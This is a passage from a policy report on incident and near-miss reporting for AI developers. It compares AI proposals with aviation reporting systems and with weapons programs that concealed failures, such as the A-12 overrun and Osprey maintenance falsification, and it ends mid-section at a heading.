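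The NTSB's civil investigations give families more information. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI91-206(I)* (2004), an instruction on joint investigations, explains that relevant testimony to the NTSB goes into the public record. The NTSB's finding on the cause is also public, but lawyers can't use it as evidence in court. The military could copy part of this by publishing its boards' conclusions while keeping the testimony confidential. In a crash with two or three survivors, though, the conclusions might reveal what a witness had said.

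### What researchers and companies propose for AI

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) is the fullest comparison of reporting systems made with AI in mind. It reviews nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, dams, rail and healthcare. Wei and Heim began the work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and finished it at RAND, a policy research organization. Both organizations funded it. Neither would have to file incident reports, but both advise governments and so have a professional interest in AI policy.

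Wei and Heim found that few systems aim at both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs. Pursuing both may therefore take several systems. The table lists their seven design choices and how someone who wanted two channels might make each one.

| Design choice | Protected channel | Public channel |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Staff and developers, to a body that cannot punish | Developers, users and victims, to a regulator |
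| Type of incident | Safety, with security flaws perhaps handled separately | Safety, security and violations of rights |
| How far the danger went | Hazards and near misses | Actual harm |
| Enforcement | Usually voluntary | Mandatory |
| Identity of the reporter | Confidential or anonymous | Open for companies, with anonymity for members of the public who want it |
| What happens next | Warnings and shared lessons | Disclosure, audits and penalties |

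Some evidence supports the public channel. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari of state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Complaints of identity theft fell by about 10 percent on average, perhaps because companies became more careful. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about breaches fell by about 13 percent.

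AI companies have proposed a similar division. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) recommends formal reports to government for serious incidents and voluntary sharing for near misses. The forum is an industry body, and the brief lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies would have to file any mandatory reports, so they would benefit from the narrow definition of a reportable incident that the brief favors and from its advice that reporting companies help write that definition.

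The forum also warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. That is probably true, but if sharing doesn't trigger that duty, a company could classify a serious event as a near miss and tell only its competitors. European aviation avoids this by requiring companies to report any listed event, whatever else they do with the information. The forum's members have had a voluntary sharing agreement since March 2025. The brief credits it with concrete safety improvements but doesn't describe any, so outsiders can't judge whether companies share their embarrassing failures or mostly warn each other about attackers.

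Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI. They describe a dispute over whether mandatory reporting should cover near misses. Laws in several places already require reports of some serious AI incidents (Wei and Heim, 2026), but these laws mostly don't cover near misses. Automatic monitoring can't replace human reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38 percent of the incidents.

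*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, September 2026) considers attacks on AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The paper draws on 23 experts, some of them from Microsoft, IBM, Huawei, Qualcomm and the security company Snyk. Companies like these may have to report such attacks, and may also sell protection against them. The paper cites the European aviation Regulation 376/2014 as proof that reporting can be mandatory without the reporter being punished, and suggests a similar approach for AI. The comparison is good for individuals but weaker for companies, because the European rules remove people's names from the national database and leave the airline's name in.

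### One company among five

Anonymity protects a leading AI developer less than it protects a pilot who reports to ASRS, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots and very few such developers. If any of five companies could have had the incident, a random guess at the source has a one-in-five chance of being right. A rival that knows the incident wasn't its own has a one-in-four chance.

Each detail in a report makes it easier to identify the pilot or company involved. If each one ruled out half the remaining candidates, it would take 17 details to single out one pilot among 100,000, but at most three to single out one company among five. In practice a single detail may be enough if, for example, only one developer uses a certain kind of test environment or released a model in the month before the incident.

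Removing details from a report makes it less useful. Pustozerova and colleagues want reports on agents to include the messages an agent exchanged, what it stored in memory, which tools it used and how its parts fit together. Investigators need much of this to understand what happened, but these details also come close to describing the product. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that rare combinations of categories can identify an incident even in a report without free text. They also cite the Biological Weapons Convention, where fear of exposing trade secrets led to under-reporting.

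The Department of Defense has run into the same problem. It lets its safety centers release reports once they have removed everything that identifies the accident, but forbids release when an accident is too well known or too unusual to be "adequately sanitized." A secret report can still help the service that owns the aircraft, but an AI developer that kept its report secret would leave its competitors exposed to the same fault.

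De-identification works better when several companies share a fault, for example because they all use the same software library. A warning about the library then does not identify any one company. De-identification works worst for failures unique to one design, which are also the most likely to make a sponsor doubt the whole program.

Even perfect anonymity would offer limited protection against cancellation, because a regulator that learns that one of five companies has lost control of an agent might suspend all five. Anonymity would also prevent the regulator from ordering a repair, because it wouldn't know whose system to repair.

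### What could protect a program

An independent recipient, such as NASA for ASRS, removes the fear of reporting directly to the body that punishes. Wei and Heim add that regulators may not want to collect reports that make them look bad, and that outside bodies are under less of this pressure. But an independent recipient can't force anyone to report or to repair anything. NASA also runs a confidential system for railroads, modeled on ASRS, but its reputation evidently wasn't enough to persuade most of them to join. Only 23 of about 800 American railroads had joined by 2022, and some later withdrew because they thought the system was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, where companies compete fiercely and there are almost no unions to help run a scheme.

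Delaying or pooling the reports would make it harder to connect an incident with a company. The recipient could publish once a year, or only when a category contained at least five reports. Delay, however, leaves other developers exposed to the hazard for longer. AI companies also replace their models quickly, so a lesson published a year late may concern a system that nobody still uses. Pooling hides rare events, which are often the ones worth knowing about. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a company could also file carefully designed reports to learn about a competitor's incident. With a threshold of five, a company that filed four false reports and then saw the category appear would know that somebody else had filed a real one.

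A bar on using reports as evidence is the most established of these protections. ASRS, the European regulation and the military privilege all include some form of it, and Congress created a comparable privilege for hospitals in 2005. It helps with a problem Wei and Heim also raise, that of companies keeping fewer records because they expect to be sued. In one survey Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law kept their reports out of court.

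Victims have good reason to object to such a bar. It harms them less when they can prove the same facts from other evidence, as they often can after a plane crash from the wreckage and flight recorders. An AI developer, however, may hold all the logs itself. The bar would then have to cover only the report, and the developer would need a legal duty to keep the logs and open them to investigators. Even with the bar, a sponsor could still lose confidence in a program because of evidence that is inadmissible in court.

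The remaining option is for the sponsor to commit in advance to how it will respond. It could announce that a reported near miss will lead to a specified repair or a pause of fixed length, not cancellation. The promise would not cover a developer that concealed a near miss. The FAA does something like this for individual pilots when it records a violation but waives the penalty.

The earlier example of a quiet repair shows roughly how severe the fixed response could be. After the repair, there was a 1 percent chance that an accident would end the program and, failing that, a 5 percent chance that a leak would. Suppose the developer instead reports the fault, makes the same repair and accepts a pause. The risk of an accident is the same either way, so the developer only has to compare the pause with the risk of a leak. Reporting is the better choice as long as the pause reduces the program's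 value by less than 5 percent. If inspections and compulsory logs raised the chance of exposure to 20 percent, the sponsor could impose a pause that reduced the value by almost 20 percent, and the developer would still do better to report. The public channel therefore makes the protected one work better, because a developer that is more likely to be caught will accept stricter terms for reporting.

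Only this one of the four remedies deals directly with the fear of cancellation, but it requires the sponsor to keep its promise. In Levitt and Snyder's model, a sponsor may gain by breaking such a promise once it has heard the bad news. A legislature also can't easily bind its successors. Sometimes the sponsor ought to break the promise, because a near miss can reveal that a design is unsound. European lawmakers kept the power to take any necessary action for much the same reason.

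A sponsor could write a narrow exception in advance, such as a second near miss from the same fault, and let an outside panel apply it. Like pilots under a just culture, developers would then have to guess how someone else will classify an event before deciding whether to report it.

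## Whether weapons programs hide failures to survive

Promising not to cancel a program over a near miss makes sense only if the fear of cancellation keeps people quiet. American weapons programs are a good test because they must win funding every year. The best-documented case is the A-12, a Navy stealth bomber that never flew. Investigators later worked out who had known it was in trouble and when.

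### The A-12's missing billion

The Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics in January 1988 to develop the A-12 for its aircraft carriers. The contract had a ceiling price of $4.777 billion and called for a first flight in June 1990, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). The contractors would have to pay any costs above the ceiling.

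The A-12's contractors reported to a Navy program office under Captain Lawrence Elberfeld. That office reported to senior Navy and Pentagon officials, and ultimately to Defense Secretary Dick Cheney, who could end the program. *The A-12 Stealth Bomber* (2013), a teaching case from the management accountants' association IMA, describes several warnings that didn't make it up this chain.

| When | Who gave the warning | What it was | What happened to it |
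|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1989 | Debbie D'Angelo, the program's lead cost analyst | A final cost of $4.575 billion, or about $5 billion at worst | Elberfeld reported $4.12 billion |
| July 1989 | D'Angelo | More than $200 million over the ceiling | Elberfeld kept reporting a figure below the ceiling |
| Autumn 1989 | Tom Hafer, a Pentagon budget analyst | At least $500 million over the ceiling and two years late | Hafer's office withdrew the draft after Elberfeld and others objected |
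| March 1990 | Gary Christle, head of a Pentagon cost office | $1 billion over the ceiling and a year late | The Pentagon's acquisition chief didn't find it credible |
| May 1990 | The two contractors | Very likely over the ceiling | Navy officials kept it from the Navy's acquisition chief |

D'Angelo's written reports gave only the lowest estimate, which was standard practice in her office. Her supervisor said this gave the program manager "maximum flexibility in representing his program." She also told Elberfeld about the higher figures, and when he ignored them, she complained to her supervisor. When Hafer came to ask questions, he had to read the answers in the program office and couldn't take notes. D'Angelo had orders not to discuss the numbers with him, so she nodded slightly when he worked them out. Later, another Pentagon analyst asked her whether other estimates existed. She said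 yes but didn't offer to show them, and the analyst didn't ask to see them.

Christle found the billion-dollar overrun after about a day with the data. Abba, who worked for Christle at the time, gives a sympathetic account of what Christle did next in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (2026). John Betti, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, heard the estimate on April 4 and called the contractors. General Dynamics said the overrun might be $100 million to $300 million, which it could absorb, and McDonnell Douglas said there would be none. Betti believed them over Christle, whom he considered "a new kid on the block" on A-12 data. Cheney had also heard the billion-dollar figure in briefings, but on April 26 he told Congress that the program seemed to be reasonably well run.

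Eight days later the contractors admitted to Elberfeld that they would probably exceed the ceiling. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991), Elberfeld wanted to brief Gerald Cann, the Navy's acquisition chief, candidly. His superior, Rear Admiral John Calvert, wouldn't take Cann a problem without a solution, because "he may give me a solution I may not like." Calvert had Elberfeld cut the briefing to a two-page paper, which later shrank to one page. He then told Elberfeld not to bring the paper to a meeting with Cann about buying the first six production aircraft, and Elberfeld went to the meeting and kept quiet.

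On May 31 the Navy ordered the six aircraft for $1.198 billion. The next day, the contractors formally told the Navy that the first flight would be late, that they couldn't absorb the overrun and that the aircraft would miss some of its specifications.

### What the inquiry found

Navy Secretary Lawrence Garrett ordered an inquiry that July. Chester Paul Beach, a senior Navy lawyer, led a team that interviewed 60 people and collected about 9,000 documents. Beach concluded that the existing controls could have revealed the problems if people had used them properly. He also found that the contractors should have reported the expected overrun during the spring review, that Elberfeld's forecasts were unreasonably optimistic, and that Calvert had failed to keep Cann fully informed.

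The inquiry came close to identifying fear for the program as a motive. According to Abba, it found that an admiral had suppressed the cost figures so that they wouldn't distract a senior official from approving the next step. Garrett said Elberfeld's superiors should have kept a broader perspective than one "focused solely on the perceived interests of the program." Neither statement suggests that the officials were mainly afraid of punishment. Calvert's remark also fits, since he worried about what Cann might do to the program.

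There were other motives. The contractors depended on progress payments, which the Navy would have cut if anyone had forecast an overrun, and Beach thought this encouraged optimism. Some Pentagon staff didn't want to challenge their superiors. Secrecy kept the figures from many people who might have questioned them. Elberfeld may simply have believed that costs would come down, and Beach accepted that Elberfeld had repeatedly warned his superiors of major challenges. Christensen's *An Analysis of Cost Overruns on Defense Acquisition Contracts* reports that Garrett told Congress the managers were "can do" people who didn't readily admit failure.

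The analysts had more personal reasons to keep quiet than anyone else. According to congressional investigators, D'Angelo and Hafer both received lower performance ratings. Yet both put their estimates forward, and managers who wanted the program to continue did not pass their warnings on. Immunity might have spared the analysts some trouble, but Calvert would still have blocked their figures. Better reporting would not have been enough either, because Christle's warning reached the top and Betti dismissed it.

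Keeping quiet about its problems didn't save the A-12, which by January 1991 was about 8,000 pounds overweight and 18 months behind schedule. Cheney refused to bail out the contractors, and the Navy terminated the contract for default, though the contractors disputed that they had defaulted. Cheney's spokesman said the main problem was money, because nobody could tell Cheney how much more the program would cost. Cheney was also angry that he had given Congress false assurances. Calvert and another admiral were disciplined, Betti resigned, and Elberfeld lost his post and, according to the IMA case, his promotion to admiral.

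The timing is hard to reconcile with the model in which contractors report delays because they know the delays will come out. A billion-dollar overrun was bound to come out, and the contractors announced it less than a month after Calvert decided to withhold it from Cann. Calvert may have hoped to find a solution first. Someone who needs one more approval can benefit greatly from a few weeks of silence, even when exposure is certain.

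### How common this was

Beach blamed an "abiding cultural problem" and thought other programs probably had it too. One inquiry can't establish that, but cost records exist for many programs that nobody investigated.

Defense contractors have to report what they have spent and how much of the planned work they have finished. In April 1990 the A-12 program was 37 percent complete, and each dollar spent had produced about 77 cents' worth of planned work. The program had overrun its budget by $459 million, but the contractors predicted a final overrun of only $354 million, which meant doing the remaining work for $105 million less than planned. Christensen studied 64 completed contracts and found that overruns tended to grow, so a recovery like this was very unlikely.

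Christensen (1994) later examined 64 contracts in *Cost overrun optimism* and found that contractors and government offices both underestimated the final overrun throughout the life of the contracts. This held for all three services and for aircraft, ships and ground weapons. The study is better evidence of a general habit than the A-12 is, because its contracts weren't selected for causing a scandal. But we can't tell from the figures whether people hid the overruns or sincerely expected to recover from them.

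Cost estimates seem to have become more realistic after the A-12 was cancelled. Christensen examined 120 later contracts in *Is the Cumulative SCI-Based EAC an Upper Bound to the Final Cost* (2004). Official estimates now tended to be higher than those from two standard formulas, which he took as a sign that people were suppressing bad news less. If he was right, candor increased after a very public cancellation. But the Pentagon had also begun to require managers to justify any estimate lower than the one from one of the formulas, which would have raised estimates regardless of whether anyone feared cancellation. The official estimates may also still have been too low, because early in a contract even the higher of the two formula estimates fell 18 percent short of the final cost on average.

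### Avoiding the test

Unlike Elberfeld, who had unwelcome figures to pass on or hold back, a manager who postpones a difficult test has nothing to report. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, came to see such delays as a routine problem in weapons development.

In December 1992, GAO doubted that it was reasonable to expect objective risk assessments or thorough tests from people whose programs might be canceled as a result. In another report that month, GAO argued that lasting improvement would require different incentives. GAO's *Successful Application to Weapon Acquisitions Requires Changes in DOD's Environment* (1998) found that managers thought admitting high risk would invite criticism and lose them funding. GAO said these managers believed their programs served the national interest and did what seemed right under pressure.

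GAO's *A More Constructive Test Approach Is Key to Better Weapon System Outcomes* (2000) gives the fullest account. Test results helped decide whether a program got its next installment of money, so managers had reasons to put off hard tests and limit open discussion of the results. Without a valid test result, a program's supporters could keep claiming the performance they had projected.

One example was the Theater High Altitude Area Defense system (THAAD), a missile for shooting down other missiles. To meet an early deadline, its managers cut back ground tests over the objections of their test staff. Many parts went into flight tests without being tested on the ground, and some of them contributed to failures. The contractor also built the first test missiles without the usual measuring instruments, so there was less data to examine when one failed. According to the test staff, the program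 manager thought the instruments weighed too much.

The case of DarkStar, an unmanned reconnaissance aircraft, has more to do with safety. After its first flight, testers questioned whether it was stable enough to fly. Managers overruled them to stay on schedule, and DarkStar crashed during its initial flight tests. The safety board that investigated found that schedule and budget had repeatedly driven decisions. The testers had already reported the danger, so a confidential reporting channel would have added little unless it reached someone willing to delay the flight.

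The managers of the Navy's SLAM-ER missile ran more than 6,000 tests, but their test plan did not cover serious problems with an earlier version. In some tests, the ground crew heated the target area to help the missile's heat-sensing seeker find it. When testers later criticized the missile's performance in more realistic conditions, program officials thought the testers were trying to end the program.

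### What the commercial firms did differently

GAO compared these programs with companies known for good product development, including Boeing, Intel and DuPont. These companies committed to a product in full at the start, so a failed test didn't put its funding at risk. The manager of Boeing's 777 program called test problems "gems to be mined." Boeing had needed 300 engineers to deal with problems it found late in an earlier airliner, the 747-400. With better testing, it cut changes, errors and rework on the 777 by more than 60 percent.

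A flaw in the original Pentium chip cost Intel about $500 million in replacements. Intel then encouraged its testers to look for faults, and asked them, rather than the designers, whether a chip design was ready for the next stage. DuPont stopped counting a test as a failure when the product broke, as long as the company learned something. It also often rewarded teams for showing that their own project no longer deserved resources, much as Levitt and Snyder recommend based on their model.

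The comparison supports the idea that people are more candid when a failed test doesn't threaten the program, but it doesn't isolate the effect. The companies also spent their own money, used more proven technology, often finished a product in under two years, and would lose customers if the product didn't work. GAO chose them because they were unusually good and warned that they didn't represent commercial industry as a whole, so a less admired company might hide problems as readily as a weapons program does.

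GAO originally recommended that the Pentagon stop scheduling major tests in the same budget year as major funding decisions. Programs would then have had time to fix faults before a funding decision, without relying on the sponsor to promise leniency. The Pentagon objected that this would delay weapons and raise costs, and GAO instead recommended requiring weapons to reach a certain level of maturity before major approvals. GAO marked all its 1998 recommendations as implemented, but noted that congressional hearings on immature technology had not yet changed funding decisions on individual programs.

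### If programs rarely die

GAO's own evidence suggests that managers have little reason to hide failures, because failures seldom end programs. GAO found that the Pentagon usually responded to bad test results with more time and money, and that "only rarely are programs terminated." THAAD survived eight consecutive flight-test failures, though it came close to cancellation and took eight years to develop instead of four. DarkStar got twice its original budget after the crash, although the Pentagon eventually ended it.

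Managers of weapons programs may have a strong incentive to delay bad news even if few programs are canceled. A funding cut or a year's delay may be enough to make a manager avoid a test. Programs may also survive bad news partly because it arrives late. Suppose a weapon has a 30 percent chance of a serious fault. If an early test would reveal the fault, and the sponsor would then cancel half the time, the test carries a 15 percent risk of cancellation. If the fault emerges only after the sponsor has spent most of the money, the sponsor might cancel one time in ten, and the risk falls to 3 percent. This example isn't evidence that managers think this way, and late failures do sometimes end a program. The Pentagon canceled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun over its test results after spending most of the development money.

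### From hidden costs to hidden dangers

The A-12 never flew, so nobody had a near miss to report. People who would hide a billion-dollar cost overrun might still report a dangerous fault, because the two kinds of news differ in important ways.

Cost overruns appear in the accounts every month, which is how D'Angelo, Hafer and Christle could each find the A-12's, whereas a near miss may leave no record. But a sensible sponsor would rarely cancel a program over a near miss, so the developer has less reason to hide one. People may also feel worse about hiding a danger from their colleagues than about hiding a cost overrun. The A-12 is good evidence that officials will withhold bad news to protect a program, but only indirect evidence about safety reporting.

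Two Ospreys, the Marine Corps' tilting-rotor aircraft, crashed in 2000, killing 19 Marines in Arizona in April and four in North Carolina in December. The Pentagon had been about to decide whether to begin full-rate production. In January 2001, someone claiming to be a mechanic in the Osprey training squadron sent the Navy secretary's office an anonymous letter and a secret recording. The sender alleged that the squadron was reporting grounded aircraft as fit to fly. On the tape, a man identified as the squadron's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Odin Leberman, told Marines to misstate maintenance data because the program was in jeopardy until the production decision.

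The Marine Corps removed Leberman from command, and the Defense Department's inspector general took over the investigation. The investigation confirmed that the squadron had falsified records. The Marine Corps later reprimanded Leberman and another officer. It said the false records had nothing to do with either crash.

This is the clearest evidence of the motive, because the commander gave it as his reason at the time. The squadron misreported how often the aircraft could fly, rather than a near miss. But crews and commanders also use maintenance records to judge whether an aircraft is safe, so falsifying them to please a sponsor can put people at risk. The person who exposed the falsification did so anonymously and provided a recording that made the claim hard to dismiss.

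### The Osprey survived

The Osprey's history is evidence against the theory that one disaster ends a program. Cheney tried to cancel it over cost as early as 1989, but Congress kept funding it. After the crashes in 2000, the military grounded the aircraft for well over a year and then resumed testing, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in 2005. Four more fatal crashes in 2022 and 2023 killed 20 people. The services grounded their Ospreys for about three months after the last of these, then resumed flights.

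In December 2025 GAO and the Navy's aircraft command published separate reviews of the Osprey. Both found that serious risks had gone unresolved for years. GAO also found that the services flying the aircraft didn't routinely share information about hazards and accidents with one another, although the military safety privilege doesn't forbid it. The program already knew about many of the dangers but had not fixed them or made sure that everyone who flew the aircraft heard about them. A long-established program may fail in these ways without any fear of cancellation.

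Recent tests of unmanned boats raise the separate question of how much the public hears about failures. In the summer of 2025, a drone boat made by BlackSea Technologies suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it in a Navy test off California. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The captain declined medical treatment. In another test a few weeks later, a drone boat stalled, and a second one hit it and ran over its deck. One boat was made by BlackSea and the other by its rival Saronic. The public learned of both incidents that August from Reuters, which had obtained videos of the collision.

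The Navy was running these tests, so it didn't need the companies to tell it that something had gone wrong. The Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software, but it didn't abandon drone boats. That response was fairly measured, but it might still discourage a software supplier from reporting a fault that no one else has seen. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen boats using software from another company, Anduril, had stopped in the water during a Navy exercise in May. Anduril responded publicly that it expects failures in testing, which is easier for a company to say when it has many products and an eager customer.

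### Counting programs ended by one accident

Nobody seems to have published a count of military programs that ended because of a single accident. To produce one, researchers would have to list every program that had a serious accident, including those that carried on, and count how many closed within a few years. They would also need to compare that closure rate with the rate for similar programs that had no accident, because weapons programs also end over cost, politics or a change in the threat.

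None of the programs described here was clearly cancelled because of a single incident. The A-12 ended before its first flight. THAAD and the Osprey survived repeated failures, and DarkStar got more money after its crash before the Pentagon cancelled it. SWORDS faded away without any known injury. These are only a handful of cases, chosen because somebody investigated or wrote about them, so they can't show how often such cancellations happen. They do show that a major program with strong support can survive accidents that kill many people, though a small program with three robots and few defenders might not.

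The A-12 and Osprey cases can't show how often programs hide bad news, because we know only about the cases that were exposed. Beach investigated the A-12 because Cheney had given Congress false assurances, and the Osprey records came to light because someone made a tape.

Leberman's squadron falsified its records for a program that went on to survive two disasters and enter full production. If an exaggerated fear of cancellation can lead people to falsify records, a sponsor might get more candid reports just by publishing what happened to earlier programs after they reported a failure.

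## Whether protection brings in more reports

The weapons cases show people keeping quiet to save a program, but nobody in those cases made reporting safer and then counted the reports. Aviation authorities have done roughly that several times. They offered or withdrew protection while flying continued much as before, and they kept some record of how many reports arrived. Something besides the protection usually changed too, so these were not clean experiments.

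### Four years of immunity for American pilots

The FAA had been asking pilots since 1959 to report near midair collisions voluntarily, but it came to believe that many kept quiet for fear of punishment and that those who did report often left out anything useful. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), a circular to pilots and controllers, announced a one-year trial in which the agency would not punish anyone involved in a reported near midair collision, even if the report revealed a violation. The person reporting could also ask the FAA in writing to keep the report and the names in it from the public.

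A year later, the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1968) called the reporting "successful" and extended the policy through 1969. *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) extended it again, to the end of 1971. By the second extension, the agency had begun making changes to reduce the risk of collisions, and it wanted to keep the reporting rules the same while it measured the effect of those changes. According to an FAA chronology on the website Aireform, the first year's reports showed that most of the hazardous encounters had happened in crowded airspace near large airports, where flights under air traffic control mixed with pilots flying by sight.

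Reports averaged 1,620 a year under immunity, which ended on December 31, 1971. In 1972 the FAA counted 231, a fall of 86 percent. These figures come from *Deregulation and Air Travel Safety*, a 1987 article by the economists McKenzie and Shughart. The FAA's circulars gave the immunity to pilots, controllers and other people involved, although the article says airlines received it.

Yearly report counts don't seem to be readily available for 1968 to 1971 or for earlier years. We therefore can't tell whether reports rose when immunity began or whether they were already falling before it ended.

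The FAA also changed how pilots reported. Under the old policy, pilots could mail a postage-free form straight to Washington. The FAA canceled the form when it ended immunity and asked pilots to radio, phone or visit a local office instead. This was easier in one respect, since the old procedure called for a written report as well as an initial one by radio or phone. But local offices could lose reports, as they did in 1983 and 1984. If the FAA lost 49 percent of the reports in 1972, as it did in the worse of those two years, pilots actually made about 450, still 72 percent below the average under immunity.

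Near misses may also have become less common because of what the FAA learned from the study, but they are unlikely to have fallen by six-sevenths in a year. In 1986, domestic airlines flew about two and a half times as many passenger-miles as in 1972, and the FAA had repaired its counting. Yet pilots and crews reported only about half as many near misses as they had under immunity. The loss of protection is the most likely explanation for most of the drop.

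It is unclear whether immunity or anonymity mattered more. In *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972), the FAA withdrew immunity and stopped offering to keep names from the public. Eisenbraun notes that the agency later concluded that people's willingness to report had depended significantly on its ability to preserve their anonymity. The FAA had also assured pilots in 1972 that its response to reports would be "of a positive rather than disciplinary nature," but this statement of good intentions evidently meant much less to them than a definite promise.

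While the American immunity was still in force, Norman Tebbit, a British member of Parliament and former airline pilot, asked the government in Parliament to suspend discipline over reported "air misses" for a trial period, to find out how many there were (Hansard, 1971). Anthony Grant, a trade minister, refused, saying there was "no evidence that the possibility of disciplinary action deters pilots" from reporting. Tebbit replied that traffic controllers had told him the opposite.

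Another member then asked how many air misses pilots had reported the year before, and how many Grant thought there had really been. Grant couldn't give exact figures, because the authorities had only recently agreed to publish any. His statement about the evidence may have been true, but the government was unlikely to come across such evidence when it had no independent count and no period of immunity for comparison. Tebbit's trial would have produced some evidence by providing such a period.

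### What publicity can do by itself

People also report more near misses when near misses are in the news. FAA staff admitted to McKenzie and Shughart that their counts were highly sensitive to attention from the press and Congress. In 1986 an airliner and a small plane collided over Cerritos, a suburb of Los Angeles. The next year, reports of near midair collisions to NASA's ASRS rose from 363 to 528 (Shuch, 1993, *Near Midair Collisions*).

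Shuch, a commercial pilot and flight instructor, wanted to know whether near misses had become more common or pilots had become more willing to report them. He looked at how often both pilots in an encounter filed a report. If the two decide independently, the share of encounters with double reports rises as pilots become more willing to report. There were 6 double reports in 1986 and 14 in 1987. Shuch concluded that pilots had become more willing to report and that the number of near misses had stayed about the same, although this conclusion is based on small counts.

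The same method can estimate how many near misses go unreported. From 1983 to 1989, ASRS received reports of 2,680 near midair collisions, and in 55 of them both pilots reported. Shuch calculated that there were about 20,000 a year and that 2 percent were reported to ASRS. But his formula uses the same probability for an encounter being reported at all and for each pilot reporting it. If each of the two pilots reports with probability q, both report with probability q², and at least one does with probability 2q − q². With Shuch's totals, q is about 4 percent, so ASRS received reports of about 8 percent of roughly 4,900 near misses a year. The correction doesn't affect his conclusion about 1987.

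The true number was probably higher, because a frightening encounter makes both pilots more likely to report it. Some pilots told the FAA instead of NASA, but the two agencies together heard of only 1,082 near midair collisions in 1986.

Airline pilots may report a much larger share of their near misses than private pilots do. Shuch cites an FAA analyst's estimate that 75 to 95 percent of airline pilots report their near midair collisions. The estimate is apparently based on a comparison with radar around airports, which leaves out most of the sky and most private flying. So a large share of near misses, perhaps the great majority, can still go unreported even when pilots have been offered immunity and confidentiality for years.

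Shuch's figures also make it unlikely that a change in press attention accounts for the drop in American reports in 1972. A disaster that killed dozens of people raised reports by about half, whereas American pilots had filed seven times as many reports under immunity as they did in the year after it ended.

### What happened when Denmark's reports became public

Denmark's case is more relevant to organizations than the American one, because it began with publicity rather than with people losing their protection from punishment. In 1997 the Danish aviation authority had to release the contents of incident reports under the country's freedom of information law. Henning Christensen, a director at the authority, described the result in a 2007 presentation (*Learning from Incidents*). Airlines and other operators criticized the authority, and the accident investigation board stopped giving it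 additional information. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level.

The release allowed journalists to read what had gone wrong on named airlines' flights. Pilots faced no new punishment, because they already risked prosecution for violations they reported and the release didn't change that law. The operators' complaints suggest that the exposure bothered them a good deal, which makes the Danish drop in reports the closest thing in aviation to evidence about an organization's fear of exposure.

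The evidence is still thin. Henning Christensen compares only two years and doesn't give the counts for either. Pilots filed the flight reports, and a pilot can fear a newspaper story as much as an airline can, or worry that it will prompt a prosecutor to act. We don't know how many reports are missing because pilots chose not to write them and how many because companies discouraged them.

In 2001 the Danish parliament voted unanimously to change the law. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) reproduces an account by Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control. By 2000, he writes, people throughout Danish aviation were worried that controllers were not reporting aircraft that came too close together, because they feared sanctions. The new law had several parts:

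- Pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports had to report certain events, and could face a fine if they didn't.
- Anyone who reported within 72 hours was safe from prosecution and discipline, except in cases such as accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.
- The reports were exempt from freedom of information requests.
- Revealing a confidential report became an offense in itself.

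Naviair's controllers hand their reports to a supervisor, who puts them in a locked compartment that only the investigators can open. The company can still retrain controllers or take them off duty if a report shows that they are not competent to do the job, but it cannot do so as a punishment.

Denmark's civil aviation authority received 3,617 reports in 2002, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a Danish paper for an international conference. Flight reports made up 69 percent of that total and had risen by more than 75 percent compared with the old system. Through March 2007, the authority received an average of about 3,700 reports a year.

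For flight reports, the law may have done little more than reverse the drop of 1997. The paper doesn't give the starting year for the 75 percent increase, but if flight reports were still at half their 1996 level then, the increase would have brought them to only 88 percent of what they had been before the release.

The change among controllers was probably bigger. Air traffic reports made up about 24 percent of the 2002 total, or roughly 870 reports, and covered a type of event the authority had not previously heard about. Neither the conference paper nor Nørbjerg's account on SKYbrary gives the number of reports controllers filed before the law, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

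Even among controllers, protection may not explain the whole increase in reports, since reporting became compulsory on the same day. The law also made silence riskier. A controller knows that pilots have to report, and if a pilot reports the controller's mistake, the controller is safe only by reporting it too. In the terms of the earlier comparison, the law lowered r, the risk of reporting, and raised s, the risk of silence. The Danish counts don't show how much either change would have achieved alone.

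The authority learned from some of the reports that aircraft were straying onto runways, and it ran a campaign about the problem in autumn 2002. The cases were mainly leisure flights at a single airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. Reports of private pilots entering runways by mistake rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell every year to 9 in 2006. Henning Christensen interpreted the decline as a gradual improvement, which is plausible, though private pilots may also have grown tired of reporting.

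Government agencies can also be nervous about exposure, even when no one is accusing them. In 2007 NASA withheld the results of a survey of pilots, which had found that near collisions and runway interference were far more common than anyone had recognized. NASA did this because the findings might alarm passengers and harm airline profits, according to Montana Public Radio's *NASA Study Raises Concerns About Air Safety* (2007). It was protecting the airlines' business rather than pilots' names, which ASRS exists to protect. After public pressure, NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, promised to release the study without any data that could identify specific pilots.

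### Dutch controllers in court

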